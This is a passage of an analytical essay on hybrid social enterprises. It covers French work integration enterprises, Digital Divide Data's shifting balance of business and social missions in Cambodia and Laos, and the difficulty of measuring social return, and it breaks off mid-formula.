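All four enterprises had lasted more than 11 years and were larger than the average WISE. Pache and Santos chose enterprises that had tried to expand nationally, since expansion makes the conflict between the logics acute. But a study of survivors cannot show that selective coupling helped them survive. Other WISEs may have combined intact practices in the same way and then closed. An enterprise might also have grown for other reasons, such as a good contract, and only then been able to afford a brand and a head office.

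Pache and Santos judged performance by income, growth and number of trainees. Socycle employed 800 trainees, compared with 15 at the average recycling WISE, and Temporg employed 700, compared with 35 at the average temporary work WISE. These figures show how many people the enterprises reached, but not how many later found ordinary jobs. A WISE that had begun to choose the most employable applicants could have produced the same numbers.

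Interviewees had to explain decisions that were sometimes almost 20 years old. Someone who knows that an enterprise succeeded may remember a series of improvised choices as a strategy. Work&Co's leaders may have intended a "chameleon tactic", or they may have used that name only after their choices had worked. Ownership and legal form are easier to confirm from documents, so the classification of those practices is more reliable than the reasons people gave for them.

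The state's role matters most when applying these findings elsewhere. Pache and Santos conclude that hybrids can combine intact practices effectively as long as a central actor, here the state, has settled any conflict over goals. Compartamos had no such actor. Its dispute over how much profit to make was about goals, so selective coupling would not have settled it.

### Selective coupling outside France

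Selective coupling also appears in a broader survey that Mair, Mayer and Lutz report in *Navigating Institutional Plurality* (2015). They sent questions about governing boards to 169 social enterprises affiliated with the Schwab Foundation, which supports such organizations, and received 70 replies. The usual advice is that a company should have a small, powerful board that represents its shareholders, while a non-profit should have a large one that includes the people it serves.

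Some of the enterprises identified strongly with one logic and followed its prescriptions for governance. Mair and colleagues call these "conforming" hybrids and suggest that some of them may be hybrids mainly for appearances. Others, which they call "dissenting" hybrids, combined elements of both logics, defied the usual prescriptions or invented new practices. Selective coupling is therefore one of several approaches, and some hybrids hardly use it. The foundation selects enterprises with a reputation for success, so this sample also leaves out most failures.

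Compromise may be more common where two groups have similar power over the same decision. *Inside the “Hybrid” Iron Cage*, a study of how Korean universities chose their presidents between 1988 and 2006, argues that an organization is likely to adopt a hybrid practice when challengers and incumbents reach a balance of power. In the French field, different groups influenced different matters. Officials cared most about who the trainees were and who controlled the sites, and customers about consistent service. An enterprise could give each group what it wanted without making them bargain.

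### Who keeps the combination in place

The four enterprises kept most of their practices for years, but someone had to keep defending them. *Keeping an Eye on Two Goals* (Pache, Battilana and Spencer, 2018) examines the boards and managers who did this in eight French WISEs. Enterprises whose directors and managers collectively represented both logics were more likely to keep pursuing both goals, but they were also more likely to suffer governance crises that took attention away from those goals. A board whose members all represented one logic might avoid such crises, but it would be more likely to neglect one of the missions.

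Some mixed boards avoided crises by keeping the division of decision-making power stable, even if unequal, and helping the two sides understand each other. A conference paper by Pache, Battilana and Spencer (2019), *Managing Attentional Challenges in Social Enterprises*, describes boards on which one side held most of the decision rights but considered the other side's views.

*An Integrative Model of Hybrid Governance* (Pache, Battilana and Spencer, 2024) follows five WISEs over time. It describes a board structure that guarantees seats for representatives of both logics and prevents sudden shifts in membership. Leaders also work to reduce misunderstandings among directors and between the board and senior managers. Battilana, Pache and Lemmel-Hay give the example of Pierre Choux, board chair of a temporary work WISE called Idees, in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*. Choux met directors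 individually between meetings and explained each group's views to the other. The board had dinner together after its meetings, and Choux regularly invited senior managers to present their plans.

These studies come from one group of researchers working in a single field with a strong regulator, and mixed governance may be harder to maintain elsewhere. *Entrepreneurship and governance for the common good* (Boitier, Khlif and Riviere, 2024) compared social enterprises and described governance in which a business logic dominated, democratic debate was absent, and accountability served to gain legitimacy. Such an enterprise might have social practices that reassure outsiders while its important decisions follow commercial priorities.

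In *The Tightrope of Hybridity*, an interview with Pache and Zicari (2025), Pache says that some hybrids concentrate on one goal for a few years, often because of a crisis, and then turn to the other. Pache thinks this can work but prefers boards that deal with both goals all the time. Alternating between goals makes drift harder to recognize, because someone who studied such an organization only during its commercial years could mistake a temporary shift for a permanent one.

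## French work integration enterprises from 2003 to 2007: founders' social emphasis and productivity

*Harnessing Productive Tensions in Hybrid Organizations* (Battilana, Sengul and colleagues, 2015) uses data on French WISEs from 2003 to 2007. Covering five years reduces the risk of judging an enterprise by one unusually commercial or unusually social year. The data came from an annual survey by the enterprises' national federation, according to *Serve Versus Sell* (2016), an Associations Now article for people who run membership associations.

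In the study, social imprinting, a founding team's early emphasis on accomplishing the social mission, directly improved a WISE's social results. Higher economic productivity improved them too. But strongly imprinted WISEs tended to be less productive, so the founders' social emphasis also hurt trainees indirectly.

### Why a social emphasis can lower productivity

Much of the conflict inside a WISE is over how trainees spend their time. Battilana explains that trainees on the production line bring in revenue and gain work experience. In sessions with social workers, they deal with health and housing problems, write their CVs and develop the social skills they need to keep a job. A founder with a strong social emphasis will probably protect these sessions when a delivery is late, and the enterprise may keep doing so after the founder leaves.

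*Mechanisms of organizational imprinting*, a history of the German optical manufacturer Zeiss from 1846 to 1990, traces how such habits can last. The ideas of the founder and his business partner became permanent features of the company through early decisions, teaching, personal example and formal rules. In a WISE, an early rule that no supervisor may cancel a counselling session might last in the same way, with new staff coming to take it for granted.

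Lower productivity can harm trainees because most of a WISE's income comes from sales, so weak production leaves less money for counselling. Production work is also part of the training. Someone who leaves with an excellent CV but has never had to keep up with a normal working day may soon lose their next job.

Vladasel, Parker and colleagues, in *Striking a Balance*, cite the study as evidence that many employees of social enterprises put purpose before profit. They warn of "revenue drift", an excessive focus on social impact at the expense of revenue. But this focus is excessive only if the lower productivity harms the trainees more than the extra attention helps them.

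### When the total effect is positive

Suppose we judge a WISE by the percentage of its trainees who find ordinary jobs, and measure productivity by the value of what each trainee produces in a year. Strong imprinting directly raises the percentage by *a* points and lowers productivity by *c* thousand euros. Each thousand euros of productivity is worth *b* points. The total effect of imprinting is then

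*a* − *bc*.

The numbers in the table are invented to show how the result can change sign.

| Illustrative case | Direct gain (*a*) | Productivity lost per trainee (*c*) | Value of each €1,000 of productivity (*b*) | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity matters little | 8 points | €3,000 | 1 point | +5 points |
| Productivity matters a lot | 8 points | €3,000 | 4 points | −4 points |
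| Productivity matters a lot, but the enterprise loses less of it | 8 points | €1,000 | 4 points | +4 points |

In the first two rows, the founders have the same values and give up the same amount of output, but the trainees gain in one enterprise and lose in the other. The results of Battilana and colleagues fit a positive *a*, *b* and *c*, which means the two paths have opposite effects but doesn't show which effect is stronger.

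The value of *b* probably varies widely between enterprises. It should be high where losing a contract would mean dismissing a counsellor, and low where the enterprise has money in reserve. It could be negative in a very productive WISE whose trainees spend so long on the production line that nobody helps them look for work. Results from France may also not apply to other countries. Battilana cites a study by Wry and Zhao of microfinance lenders in more than 100 countries, which found that the trade-off between social and financial goals varied with the cultural context.

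A founder deciding how much to emphasize the mission needs to know the total effect. A researcher who compares equally productive WISEs will estimate only *a*, which leaves out the harm done through lower productivity and makes a social emphasis look better than it is.

### What else could explain the pattern

Five years of data are more useful for studying productivity than for studying imprinting, the lasting effect of founders' early priorities. An enterprise's productivity changes from year to year, so researchers can check whether its social results change too. Its founders' early priorities were set before 2003, so researchers have to estimate their effect by comparing enterprises, which differ in much besides their founders.

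Nobody assigned founders to enterprises at random, so those with the strongest social commitment may have gone to towns with high unemployment, where customers were scarce. Low productivity in such a town would look like a result of the founders' priorities even if the local economy had caused it.

Comparing WISEs with equal productivity can also exaggerate the direct benefit of imprinting. If a social emphasis usually lowers productivity, a strongly imprinted WISE that is as productive as the others must have some advantage that makes up for it. For example, its trainees may have been more capable from the start. Such trainees would also find jobs more easily, and their success would look like an effect of the founders' social emphasis.

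Hiring could distort the results in the other direction. If socially committed founders take on people with more serious difficulties, placement rates will understate what their enterprises achieve. Suppose half of the people one WISE hires would have found jobs without its help, and it raises that share to 55%. At another WISE, only a fifth would have found jobs on their own, and it raises the share to 40%. The first has the higher placement rate, but the second raised its share by 20 percentage points, compared with 5 at the first.

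Two studies from outside France suggest this is a real problem. *Investigating the outcome performance of work-integration social enterprises* (2014) compared one such enterprise with a for-profit organization and found no significant difference in outcomes. It concluded that the social enterprise's added value came from its different induction policy. If that means the social enterprise accepted people whom the for-profit would have turned away, a placement rate would not capture its main social contribution.

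The other study followed people who worked at American social enterprises. Their employment rate rose from 18% to 51%, and the share of their income from government transfers fell from 71% to 24%, according to REDF Workshop's *Mathematica Jobs Study*. But people usually join such an enterprise when they are out of work, and some would have found a job anyway. When the researchers used a comparison group, they concluded only that the rise in employment "might represent some improvement".

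The choice of statistical model also matters. A conference paper, *Combining social welfare and market logics*, also used a panel of French enterprises from 2003 to 2007 but proposed a different relationship. It argued that investment in the social mission improves social performance, and that imprinting and productivity both make this investment more effective. In that model, spending on counselling does more good in a WISE whose founders cared about it. The paper's results also fitted its predictions. Both accounts may be true, but because data from the same country and years can support either, the 2015 model's fit with its data is weaker evidence for that model.

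### Do founders' priorities last?

The idea of imprinting assumes that a founding team's priorities still influence an enterprise many years later. Research on ordinary companies offers some support. In *Set in Stone*, Li, Liu and colleagues used a large dataset on corporate culture and found that companies with strong or weak cultures tended to stay that way over the following decade. Stable differences between companies accounted for most of the variation, and the researchers attribute these differences to imprints from around the time of founding. But other stable factors, such as a company's industry, could also explain them.

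*When education sticks*, a study of entrepreneurship education, reports that other researchers now think imprints can fade, or that later events can reinforce or reactivate them. If imprints fade, a French WISE founded in the late 1970s might have lost most of its founders' influence by 2003, while one only a few years old might have kept nearly all of it. A measure of the founders' original emphasis would miss this difference. At Socycle, the early activists who objected to private investors may have renewed a fading imprint.

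In *Founding Team Entrepreneurial Experience, External Financing and Social Enterprise Performance*, Sahasranamam, Lall and colleagues studied social enterprises around the world and found that those whose founders had started non-profits before performed better. Such founders may care more about the mission, but they have also learned how to run this kind of organization. A study that cannot separate the two might mistake the effect of founders' experience for an effect of their social emphasis.

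*Do Hybrid Goals Pay off?* reports that Norwegian university spin-offs with both social and economic goals outperformed those with only one kind. These companies commercialize science and do not have to employ people who struggle to work, so their social goals may reduce output much less than those of a work integration enterprise. Still, the result suggests that the loss of productivity depends on what the enterprise does and how it organizes the work.

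### Two enterprises in the economic crisis

Battilana and colleagues then looked for ways a strongly imprinted WISE could lose less productivity, which is the difference between the last two rows of the table. They compared two similar French WISEs that faced similar difficulties in the global economic crisis. One came through the crisis much better, and they attribute this to how it handled disagreements between its social and commercial staff.

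That enterprise gave the two kinds of work to separate groups. Social counsellors looked after the trainees' personal development, and production supervisors were responsible for output and quality. It also created "spaces of negotiation", where members of both groups discussed the trade-offs they faced. Associations Now gives three examples. Counsellors and supervisors held a "regulation meeting" every trimester to discuss progress, and both had to contribute to the trainees' work schedules and appraisals.

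Suppose a trainee in a recycling workshop has to see a housing office on Tuesday mornings, when the lorries arrive. The supervisor needs her to unload them, but the counsellor thinks she will be evicted if she misses the appointments. With a joint schedule, they have to settle this before the week begins. They might move her to a later shift on Tuesdays, or ask another trainee to unload in exchange for a free afternoon. At the next regulation meeting, they could discuss whether she is ready for harder work, or whether the workshop should stop accepting deliveries at that hour.

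The meetings did not end the disagreements, but staff came to see them as "positive confrontations". Battilana adds that the two groups talked until they agreed on how to resolve a trade-off. Without a way to reach agreement, disputes over trainees' time could paralyse a WISE and damage its social and financial results.

Success probably depends partly on supervisors and counsellors both having real power. If supervisors could change the schedule after the meeting, the counsellors would soon stop taking the meeting seriously. The joint schedule and appraisal made it harder for supervisors to override counsellors, because both required input from the two groups. Staff also need to raise problems early, before a missed delivery or an eviction has made someone angry.

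Agreement on the enterprise's basic purpose must help too. The state enforced that agreement for French WISEs, but other hybrids have to create it themselves. Battilana describes a natural foods cooperative, studied by Ashforth and Reingen, whose bylaws committed it to low prices as well as to ecological principles and social freedom. Committees of members kept revising the bylaws by consensus. Members who cared most about prices and those who cared most about principles could both appeal to the bylaws, and neither group could claim that the other's goal didn't belong in the cooperative.

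### How far the case evidence goes

Battilana's 2018 essay attributes the finding about spaces of negotiation to the panel, but the 2015 article draws it from the comparison of cases. The finding therefore depends heavily on two enterprises rather than the many in the panel, and the more successful of the two may have had better customers or a more capable director. The meetings may also have been partly a result of success, since staff find it easier to talk calmly when their largest contract is not at risk.

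According to the passage that Associations Now quotes, the use of spaces of negotiation was linked to higher economic productivity. A WISE could also raise its productivity by letting the supervisors win every argument, which would be mission drift, so ruling out drift requires evidence about what happened to the trainees. Battilana says that the WISEs with these spaces kept both social and financial performance high. This is reassuring, though high placement rates could still come from choosing trainees who were easier to place.

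Later research by Pache and colleagues found something similar in mixed boards, which makes the general idea more plausible. But Pache and Battilana worked on both studies, so the later one is not an independent test.

### Separate roles or a shared identity

Caja Los Andes took nearly the opposite approach. Its loans served both missions at once, and it made every loan officer responsible for both. Battilana argues that a WISE could not integrate its work so fully, because its customers and beneficiaries are different people. The customer wants a working refrigerator, and the trainee who repaired it may need help with debts or a health problem.

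The two jobs also require different skills. A lender can teach a graduate one procedure for assessing traders, but a WISE without specialists would have to train every employee as both a social worker and a production supervisor. Specialists already know their work, but they arrive with different ideas of what matters, so the enterprise has to spend time on negotiation that Los Andes could largely avoid.

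Santos, Pache and Birkholz (2015), in *Making Hybrids Work*, likewise argue that the four types of social business they distinguish each need different management to avoid drift and remain financially sustainable. A shared identity seems to suit an organization in which one activity serves both missions and there is time to train people. Separate groups with regular meetings seem to suit an organization whose missions require different expertise and compete for the same hours.

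Training people in shared values can work in a large organization, but it is slow. Battilana, Bacq and Bovais studied one of Europe's largest cooperative banks, which trained its senior managers over several years and considered their commitment to its values when deciding promotions. One candidate had seen "many brilliant people fail" for not embracing those values enough. This system protects both missions if the values include both, but it may remove people who would have noticed that one was weakening.

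Shared training does not remove the trade-offs either. Avante, a Brazilian microfinance provider, had more defaults than it expected and had to choose between charging clients more and accepting lower profits. Its managers kept the interest rate the same, expecting new mobile technology to restore profitability in the following months, and it did. If the technology had failed, they would have faced the same choice again with less money. So even if a lender's loan officers all share one identity, its senior managers, who set the interest rate, may still need to meet regularly, with one arguing for the clients and another for the lender's finances.

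## Digital Divide Data: ten years of adjusting two missions

Some disagreements in a hybrid come back however often its managers settle them. A lender that cuts its interest rate this year will have to think about profit again next year. Paradox theory, which Smith and Lewis (2011), in *Toward a Theory of Paradox*, developed from earlier research, treats such tensions as paradoxes, meaning lasting contradictions between things that depend on each other. Choosing one side does not remove the contradiction. A work integration enterprise would lose its purpose if it cared only about production, and would run out of money if it cared only about counselling.

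Lewis and Smith (2014) explain in *The Yin-Yang of Management* that contingency theory, the older rival to paradox theory, assumes organizations work best when their parts fit together. A contingency theorist would ask when a hybrid should put the business first and when the mission, while paradox theorists ask how it can keep attending to both. Smith and Lewis call the result a dynamic equilibrium, in which leaders respond to the two sides in repeated cycles and never permanently resolve the tension between them.

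After classifying hybrids by centrality and compatibility, Wendy Smith and Marya Besharov studied one hybrid over ten years. *Bowing Before Dual Gods* (Smith and Besharov, 2017) follows Digital Divide Data (DDD), a non-profit that gave data-entry work to disadvantaged people in Cambodia and Laos. Both missions were central to DDD and seemed incompatible, so the earlier classification predicted severe conflict.

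### Helping the most disadvantaged, 2001 to 2004

Jeremy Hockenstein, an American with experience in management consulting, visited Cambodia in November 2000 and saw many young people crowding into internet cafes and English schools. His taxi driver spent a quarter of his $2 daily income on English lessons. Local charities taught computer skills, but most of their graduates could not find jobs. Hockenstein returned in February 2001 with four friends, and three months later they founded Digital Divide Data (DDD). Its operators would type up data for paying clients, study on scholarships and then "graduate" into better jobs.

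The founders wanted to open offices in villages, where over 80% of Cambodians lived. But data entry needs reliable electricity and an internet connection, so they started in the capital, Phnom Penh, and kept investigating what they called their "thatched hut dream". In *A Conversation with Michael Chertok, Co-founder* (Samarthya-Howard, 2025), Chertok describes visiting a computer class in a hut on stilts with a colleague who thought DDD could work there. Chertok replied that it would be a "thatched hut nightmare". In 2003 DDD opened offices in Vientiane, the capital of Laos, and in Battambang, a smaller Cambodian city where it could hire people from the surrounding villages.

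Hiring was harder because early applicants typed about eight words a minute, and one manager spent many nights redoing the work of operators who did not know how to save a file. DDD won grants to pay for computer classes at local charities and hired the best graduates. Over time, DDD came to give applicants' need more weight than their ability. The human resources manager gave priority to disabled people, orphans and rural migrants, and told the researchers, "We don't care about their skills or experience."

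In 2003 and 2004 DDD hired 18 women whom a crisis centre had helped to escape sex trafficking. A board member later recalled that the women could not read Khmer, their own language, and that DDD was trying to make them literate in a foreign one. The general manager in Phnom Penh reported that their slow progress was reducing income by 7%.

At the October 2004 board meeting, a new member who ran a multimillion-dollar business read the accounts and said DDD would be bankrupt in less than three months. It was running out of cash and had none coming in. The warning surprised the other leaders.

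### Building a viable business, 2005 to 2008

Before the next meeting, in March 2005, the chair asked board members by email what they thought DDD's mission was. Their answers fell into five groups:

- helping the most disadvantaged people
- preparing young people to lead the technology industry
- guaranteeing operators a job until they were ready to move on
- creating work in rural areas
- expanding to other countries

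After four hours of discussion, they agreed that the main goal was a sustainable business, with opportunities for disadvantaged people "encompassed within that". DDD would no longer hire people simply because they needed help.

In 2007 DDD found a way to recruit that suited both missions. A partner charity travelled around Cambodia testing the aptitude of students in their last year of school. It also assessed their poverty, with questions such as how many sheep and goats the family kept and whether it owned a television. The charity trained those who were both able and very poor, and DDD hired from this group. This method replaced explicit quotas for groups such as orphans and disabled people. It also excluded anyone who had left school early, including many people in those groups.

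The dispute over villages faded after leaders concluded that a village office would be inefficient and might divide the village by making a few families much better off than their neighbours. An office in a city could hire people who had moved there from the countryside. A new dispute then arose over how fast to grow, and in 2005 the board decided to open no more offices for several years.

DDD also began to report the finances of its business and its social programmes separately and set goals for each. By 2008 it wanted $1 million in annual revenue and 100 more operators in jobs that paid at least $100 a month. A full-time director tracked the social results.

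Some managers then pushed too hard for efficiency. In 2005 DDD asked the general manager in Phnom Penh to resign for repeatedly putting efficiency ahead of operators' development. The next year his successor, a former operator, and the regional manager told the board that managers were looking for mistakes and blaming staff for them. After reading in a newspaper that they earned about 40 cents an hour, operators formed a union and complained of exploitation. DDD changed its personnel policies and displayed its mission statement at the front of each office.

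A 2008 review found that the business covered its operating costs and employed nearly 500 people. The social results were good for staff, but DDD had made little progress in spreading its model to other organizations. Board members wanted to help more of the people who would benefit most, including those outside Southeast Asia. The Skoll Foundation, which funds social entrepreneurs, gave DDD $1 million to expand its social impact.

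### Expanding social impact, 2009 and 2010

DDD's leaders considered Vietnam and Thailand, which were close to the existing offices, and India, where DDD had an experienced business partner. They thought people in Kenya had greater need, and that the country had good enough infrastructure and potential local clients. The Rockefeller Foundation gave DDD $1 million to plan an office there.

When DDD's board discussed opening in Bhutan, a Cambodian manager asked how average incomes there compared with Cambodia's. He suggested that DDD might do better to measure its impact by the number of people it employed than by the number of countries it worked in. A Western board member recalled realizing at that moment that he or she had simply assumed more countries were better.

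Growth also made each operator's benefits harder to fund. DDD could not afford full scholarships for a thousand people, so it considered replacing some scholarships with loans. The board planned to pay for benefits from profit margins of 20% to 25% and up to $500,000 in donations. Directors also wanted to hire an experienced chief operating officer from outside. Hockenstein objected because promoting operators into management was part of the social mission.

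In 2010 managers presented four plans to a group of outside advisers they called "critical friends". The plans were for DDD to grow in Southeast Asia, advise organizations that wanted to copy it, invest in other social enterprises, or campaign for its model. After hearing the advisers, managers dropped the last three and looked for ways to expand the existing business. In October the board agreed that DDD should serve more young people directly and needed a profitable business to do so.

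### How structured flexibility works

Smith and Besharov call this pattern structured flexibility. The commitments to both missions stay stable, while leaders continually change how they interpret the missions and carry them out.

Leaders with "paradoxical frames" see the two missions as both opposed and dependent on each other. DDD's chair spoke of "the dual Gods that we bow before". He explained that an ordinary company would try to do the same work with fewer people, while DDD wanted to employ more. Yet he also thought that anyone who could consider one mission without immediately thinking of the other was heading for trouble.

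The other part is guardrails, which are the structures, expertise and outside partners tied to each mission. At DDD these included the separate accounts, the social mission director, board members from business and from charities, an Indian data company and the foundations.

Between the guardrails, leaders argue openly about a problem, reconsider what the missions mean and try something that needs little investment, such as a pilot project or a partnership, so they can easily change course. Eventually their choices favour one mission too much and they "bump up" against a guardrail, as they did when the new board member read the accounts in 2004. Then they start arguing again. DDD's board meetings served the same purpose for senior leaders as spaces of negotiation did for staff in the French enterprise.

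The study draws on 34 interviews, 13 days of observation and 295 documents chosen from more than 3,000. Hockenstein gave the researchers everything on his computer, including diary entries and letters. These records date from the time of the events, so hindsight affects them less than it does the French interviews.

The sources still lean toward the leaders' view. Only four of the interviews were with operators. One of the researchers was a friend and colleague of Hockenstein, which helps explain the remarkable access but may also have made the account kinder. Smith and Besharov chose DDD partly because it had succeeded, and they say its success was neither easy nor typical.

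They also report that DDD's leaders noticed imbalances sooner with each cycle, which made the cycles shorter. The evidence for this is thin, because the three periods lasted four, four and two years, and the last one ended in the year the researchers stopped collecting detailed data.

A more basic difficulty is that guardrails are easiest to recognize afterwards. If DDD had gone bankrupt in January 2005, the board member's warning would seem to have come too late. Grants may also explain DDD's survival. It won two grants of $1 million within a few years, when its annual revenue was about $2 million or less, and a hybrid without such donors might not have survived long enough to adjust. Researchers could test the theory by recording the guardrails in many young hybrids and then tracking which organizations survive.

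### Aspire: when the business does not work

Aspire, a British enterprise that employed homeless people, had a similar start and collapsed within five years. Tracey and Jarvis (2006) tell its story in *An Enterprising Failure*. Jarvis had managed one of its franchises, so he knew the problems firsthand but was not a neutral observer.

Two young Oxford graduates, Paul Harrod and Mark Richardson, launched Aspire in Bristol in 1999. Its employees delivered catalogues of fair trade goods door to door and collected the orders. They earned a flat wage because the founders thought commission unfair. The Bristol operation relied on volunteers and had never made a profit when the founders decided, in 2000, to create 30 outlets by the end of 2003.

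Nine franchises had opened by September 2001, and soon all of them were losing money. The catalogue offered too few products to attract many customers, and only four of the franchisees had experience of business or social enterprise. Many employees were struggling with addiction or mental illness. David Verity, the manager in Sheffield, said an employee in difficulty might need time off his round, but the franchise lost income whenever he took it.

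In 2002 investors offered another £250,000 on condition that Aspire sell only in two four-month seasons, around Easter and Christmas. This ended the year-round jobs that were Aspire's purpose. Verity said that laying people off after Christmas would "put them back in the hole that we've just dug them out of". By the end of 2003 Aspire was effectively bankrupt.

Smith, Gonin and Besharov (2013), in *Managing Social-Business Tensions*, present Aspire as an organization that ruined itself by putting its social mission first. Tracey and Jarvis's account also supports a simpler explanation, that Aspire failed because it copied an untested business nine times, which would probably have ruined an ordinary catalogue company too.

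DDD's leaders had also expanded quickly and hired people who found the work very hard. But they stopped opening offices when they learned how little cash they had, while Harrod remained convinced that the catalogue could be profitable and raised more money for it. Aspire had something like a guardrail, since its investors forced a change for the sake of the business, but the change damaged the social mission without making the catalogue profitable. Guardrails can help leaders notice that they have gone too far in one direction, but the organization still needs a product that enough people want to buy.

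### Who gets to manage the paradox?

Paradox theory advises people to accept contradictory demands and respond creatively. In *The Dark Side of Organizational Paradoxes*, Berti and Simpson (2021) object that this advice assumes everyone is free to choose a response. They describe "pragmatic paradoxes", in which a subordinate receives contradictory orders and has no right to question them.

Berti and Simpson give the example of an army barber whose commander orders him to shave only those soldiers who cannot shave themselves. If he shaves himself he disobeys the order, if he stays unshaven he breaks regulations, and if he points out the problem he is insubordinate. An operator at a company like DDD would be in a similar position if her supervisor told her to take time to learn and also to meet a strict daily quota, then treated her questions as laziness. DDD's directors, by contrast, could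 spend four hours discussing what the mission meant. In Berti and Simpson's view, telling the operator to become more comfortable with paradox would be blaming the victim.

The operators' union shows why this matters. DDD's leaders thought operators were unfamiliar with the idea of a social enterprise, so they explained it to them. Smith, Gonin and Besharov add that operators had also objected to seeing themselves in marketing material that stressed the social mission. Four interviews with operators are too few to tell whether they misunderstood DDD or understood it well and wanted higher pay.

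*Paradox enactment* (Berti, Clegg and colleagues, 2026) goes further, arguing that power helps determine which tensions an organization recognizes. It cites Volkswagen, where powerful people demanded a diesel car that was fast, cheap and clean. The available technology could not produce one, and the company's climate of fear made failure unacceptable. At DDD, belief in both missions spread partly because leaders recruited people who shared it, while those who cared about only one mission left. Like the cooperative bank's promotion system, this may have removed people who would have noticed one mission weakening.

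Li's reply to Berti and Simpson, *Solving paradox by reducing expectation*, argues that closing gaps in power is often impractical and that people can always escape a paradox by expecting less. Berti and Simpson answered that people caught in pragmatic paradoxes lack the power to negotiate the demands on them. Li's advice describes what DDD's board did in 2005, when it gave up hiring people regardless of skill. This made the directors' problem easier but hurt people whom DDD would previously have hired, who had no part in the decision.

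### Adaptation or drift?

If leaders may keep reinterpreting the mission, they can describe almost any change as adaptation. DDD's founding documents offer a fixed standard for judging such changes. The first funding proposal said that the "first priority" was high-quality service, which required the best talent in Cambodia. Beyond that, it said, DDD would favour people who would otherwise struggle to find well-paid work. By this standard, DDD departed from its original order of priorities through its hiring in 2003 and 2004, and the board's decision in 2005 restored it.

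The early business plan, however, named the people DDD meant to help, including disabled people and women at risk of being drawn into sex work. By that standard, DDD moved away from part of its mission. The 2008 correction did not reverse this, because it led mainly to plans for reaching more people, and Smith and Besharov describe no return to the quotas. DDD therefore came to help many more people while becoming less open to those hardest to employ. Whether that counts as drift depends on whether helping more people mattered more than helping the groups named in the plan.

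Chertok's comments in 2025 raise the same question. He said that recruits are "not always from the poorest families" and that some have already started further education. He attributes this to economic growth, which is plausible for Cambodia but less convincing for Laos, which he says has developed much less. If DDD still had the answers to its partner's questions about goats and televisions, researchers could compare each year's recruits with other families of the time. That would show whether DDD had moved away from the poor or whether fewer people were as poor as before.

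DDD's leadership has changed too. In 2015 it hired a former corporate executive as president, who asked, "What are my guardrails?" Leaders then wrote down the social limits within which he could expand the business. Hockenstein is now chairman, and the chief executive is Sameer Raina, who spent about 20 years in outsourcing. In *A Conversation with Sameer Raina, CEO* (Samarthya-Howard, 2025), Raina says that DDD looks at decisions "first from a commercial lens" and then works back to what is right for employees. He also calls inclusivity the most important part of growth and says that the board gives equal weight to commercial and social voices. Both a leader with a paradoxical frame and the head of an ordinary company with a good cause might talk this way.

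In its 25th-anniversary report, Digital Divide Data (2026) gives earned revenue of $10.3 million, an operating profit of $517,000 and donations of $1.6 million for 2025. The profit was about 5% of revenue, well below the 20% to 25% margin that the board had planned in 2009, and donations were more than three times the planned maximum. The two margins may be based on different definitions of profit, but DDD's social programmes still seem to depend on donors much more than the board had intended. Chertok says that the business took about 23 years to become profitable, which suggests that covering operating costs in 2008 was a more modest achievement than it sounds.

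Most of Digital Divide Data's work has moved from digitizing documents to preparing data for AI systems. Its *Corporate information* lists services that include labelling data and helping to adjust language models using human feedback. In Cambodia, a project to collect Khmer speech and text gave work to operators whose other projects were ending. This fits the chair's earlier description of the company as one that looks for ways to keep people employed.

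The larger change is Career Connect, a programme that prepares young people for jobs at other companies. It costs about $380 per participant, compared with $3,000 for DDD's own four-year work-study programme. Career Connect placed 509 Cambodians in jobs in 2025, and DDD hopes to place 1,150 in 2026, more than twice the 524 people its Cambodian office employs. Years earlier, a funder had pressed DDD to split its business from its social activities. The board refused because it thought keeping them together preserved a "healthy tension". Career Connect separates them in part, since most of the people it helps never work for DDD. The business could replace many of its operators with software while DDD helped a growing number of young people.

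## How unequal measurement of money and social benefit shifts effort

Digital Divide Data's operating profit for 2025 is its revenue minus its costs. A comparable figure for the 509 people Career Connect placed in jobs that year would leave out those who would have found similar jobs without the programme, but nobody can observe who they are. The count also gives a job that lasts a month the same weight as one that lasts ten years.

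Profit is measured in a single unit, so managers can add the income from typing to the income from labelling data. Auditors check the total, and a bad month shows up within weeks. Social benefits such as a steady wage and a safe home can't be added together, and they may take years to appear.

In *Meaning, Mission, and Measurement*, Beer, Micheli and Besharov (2022) studied two British social enterprises, which they call Organic Earth and Youth Futures, that struggled to measure their social benefit. A manager at Organic Earth, which promotes organic gardening, thought the public was becoming more aware of the environment but wondered how much of that was due to Organic Earth. Youth Futures houses and supports homeless people aged 16 to 25. A placement officer there asked whether success meant finding someone a home, the person keeping it for six months, or the person also getting the right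 training and work in that time. Youth Futures didn't have the staff to follow up with people.

A board that receives monthly financial and social reports will know quickly when the business is failing, but may have only an impression that the organization is failing at its mission.

### Putting a price on a gardening scheme

One remedy is to express social benefit in money too. Social return on investment (SROI) is the ratio of a programme's social value to its cost. Analysts ask the people involved what changed, count the changes and give each one a financial proxy, a price for something nobody buys directly. They should also deduct any change that would have happened anyway.

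Organic Earth had outsiders calculate the social value of one project, which came to about £7 for every £1 spent, or 1:7. A manager told Beer and colleagues that the ratio would be useful if a funder had to choose between a gardening scheme at 1:7 and a walking scheme at 1:4.

The figures below are invented, but they show how much such a ratio depends on assumptions. Suppose a gardening scheme costs £50,000 and 100 participants become healthier. If a share *d* of them would have improved anyway, each year of better health is worth *v*, and the improvement lasts *T* years, then

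SROI = 100 × (1 − *d*) × *v* × *T* / £50,000.

| Assumptions | Would have improved anyway (*d*) | Value per person per year (*v*) | Years (*T*) | Value per £1 spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 30% | £1,000 | 5 | £7.00 |
| More people would have improved anyway | 60% | £1,000 | 5 | £4.00 |
| The benefit also fades sooner | 60% | £1,000 | 2 | £1.60 |
| Better health is also worth less | 60% | £500 | 2 | £0.80 |

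The participants and the gardens are the same in every row, so the one changed assumption accounts for the whole difference between 1:7 and 1:4. The funder would therefore learn little from comparing the two schemes unless the analysts had made the same assumptions about both. The ratio is more useful for tracking a single programme over several years, as long as nobody changes the proxies.

Financial accounts also rest on judgment. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, note that because assets are so hard to value, accountants mostly write them down from their original cost on fixed schedules. But a company that overstates its financial results eventually runs out of cash, whereas an enterprise that overestimates its social return may never find out, and may raise more money in the meantime.

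### Two tasks and one bonus

Holmstrom and Milgrom mainly study what happens when an employer wants several things from a worker and can measure some better than others. They give the example of paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Some teachers might also cheat, like one in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving pupils the answers to improve her own rating.

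Suppose a worker puts effort *t*₁ into a financial task and *t*₂ into a social task. Her employer pays her 0.6 per unit for the financial task and 0.4 for the social one. If the cost to her depends only on her total effort, she will maximize

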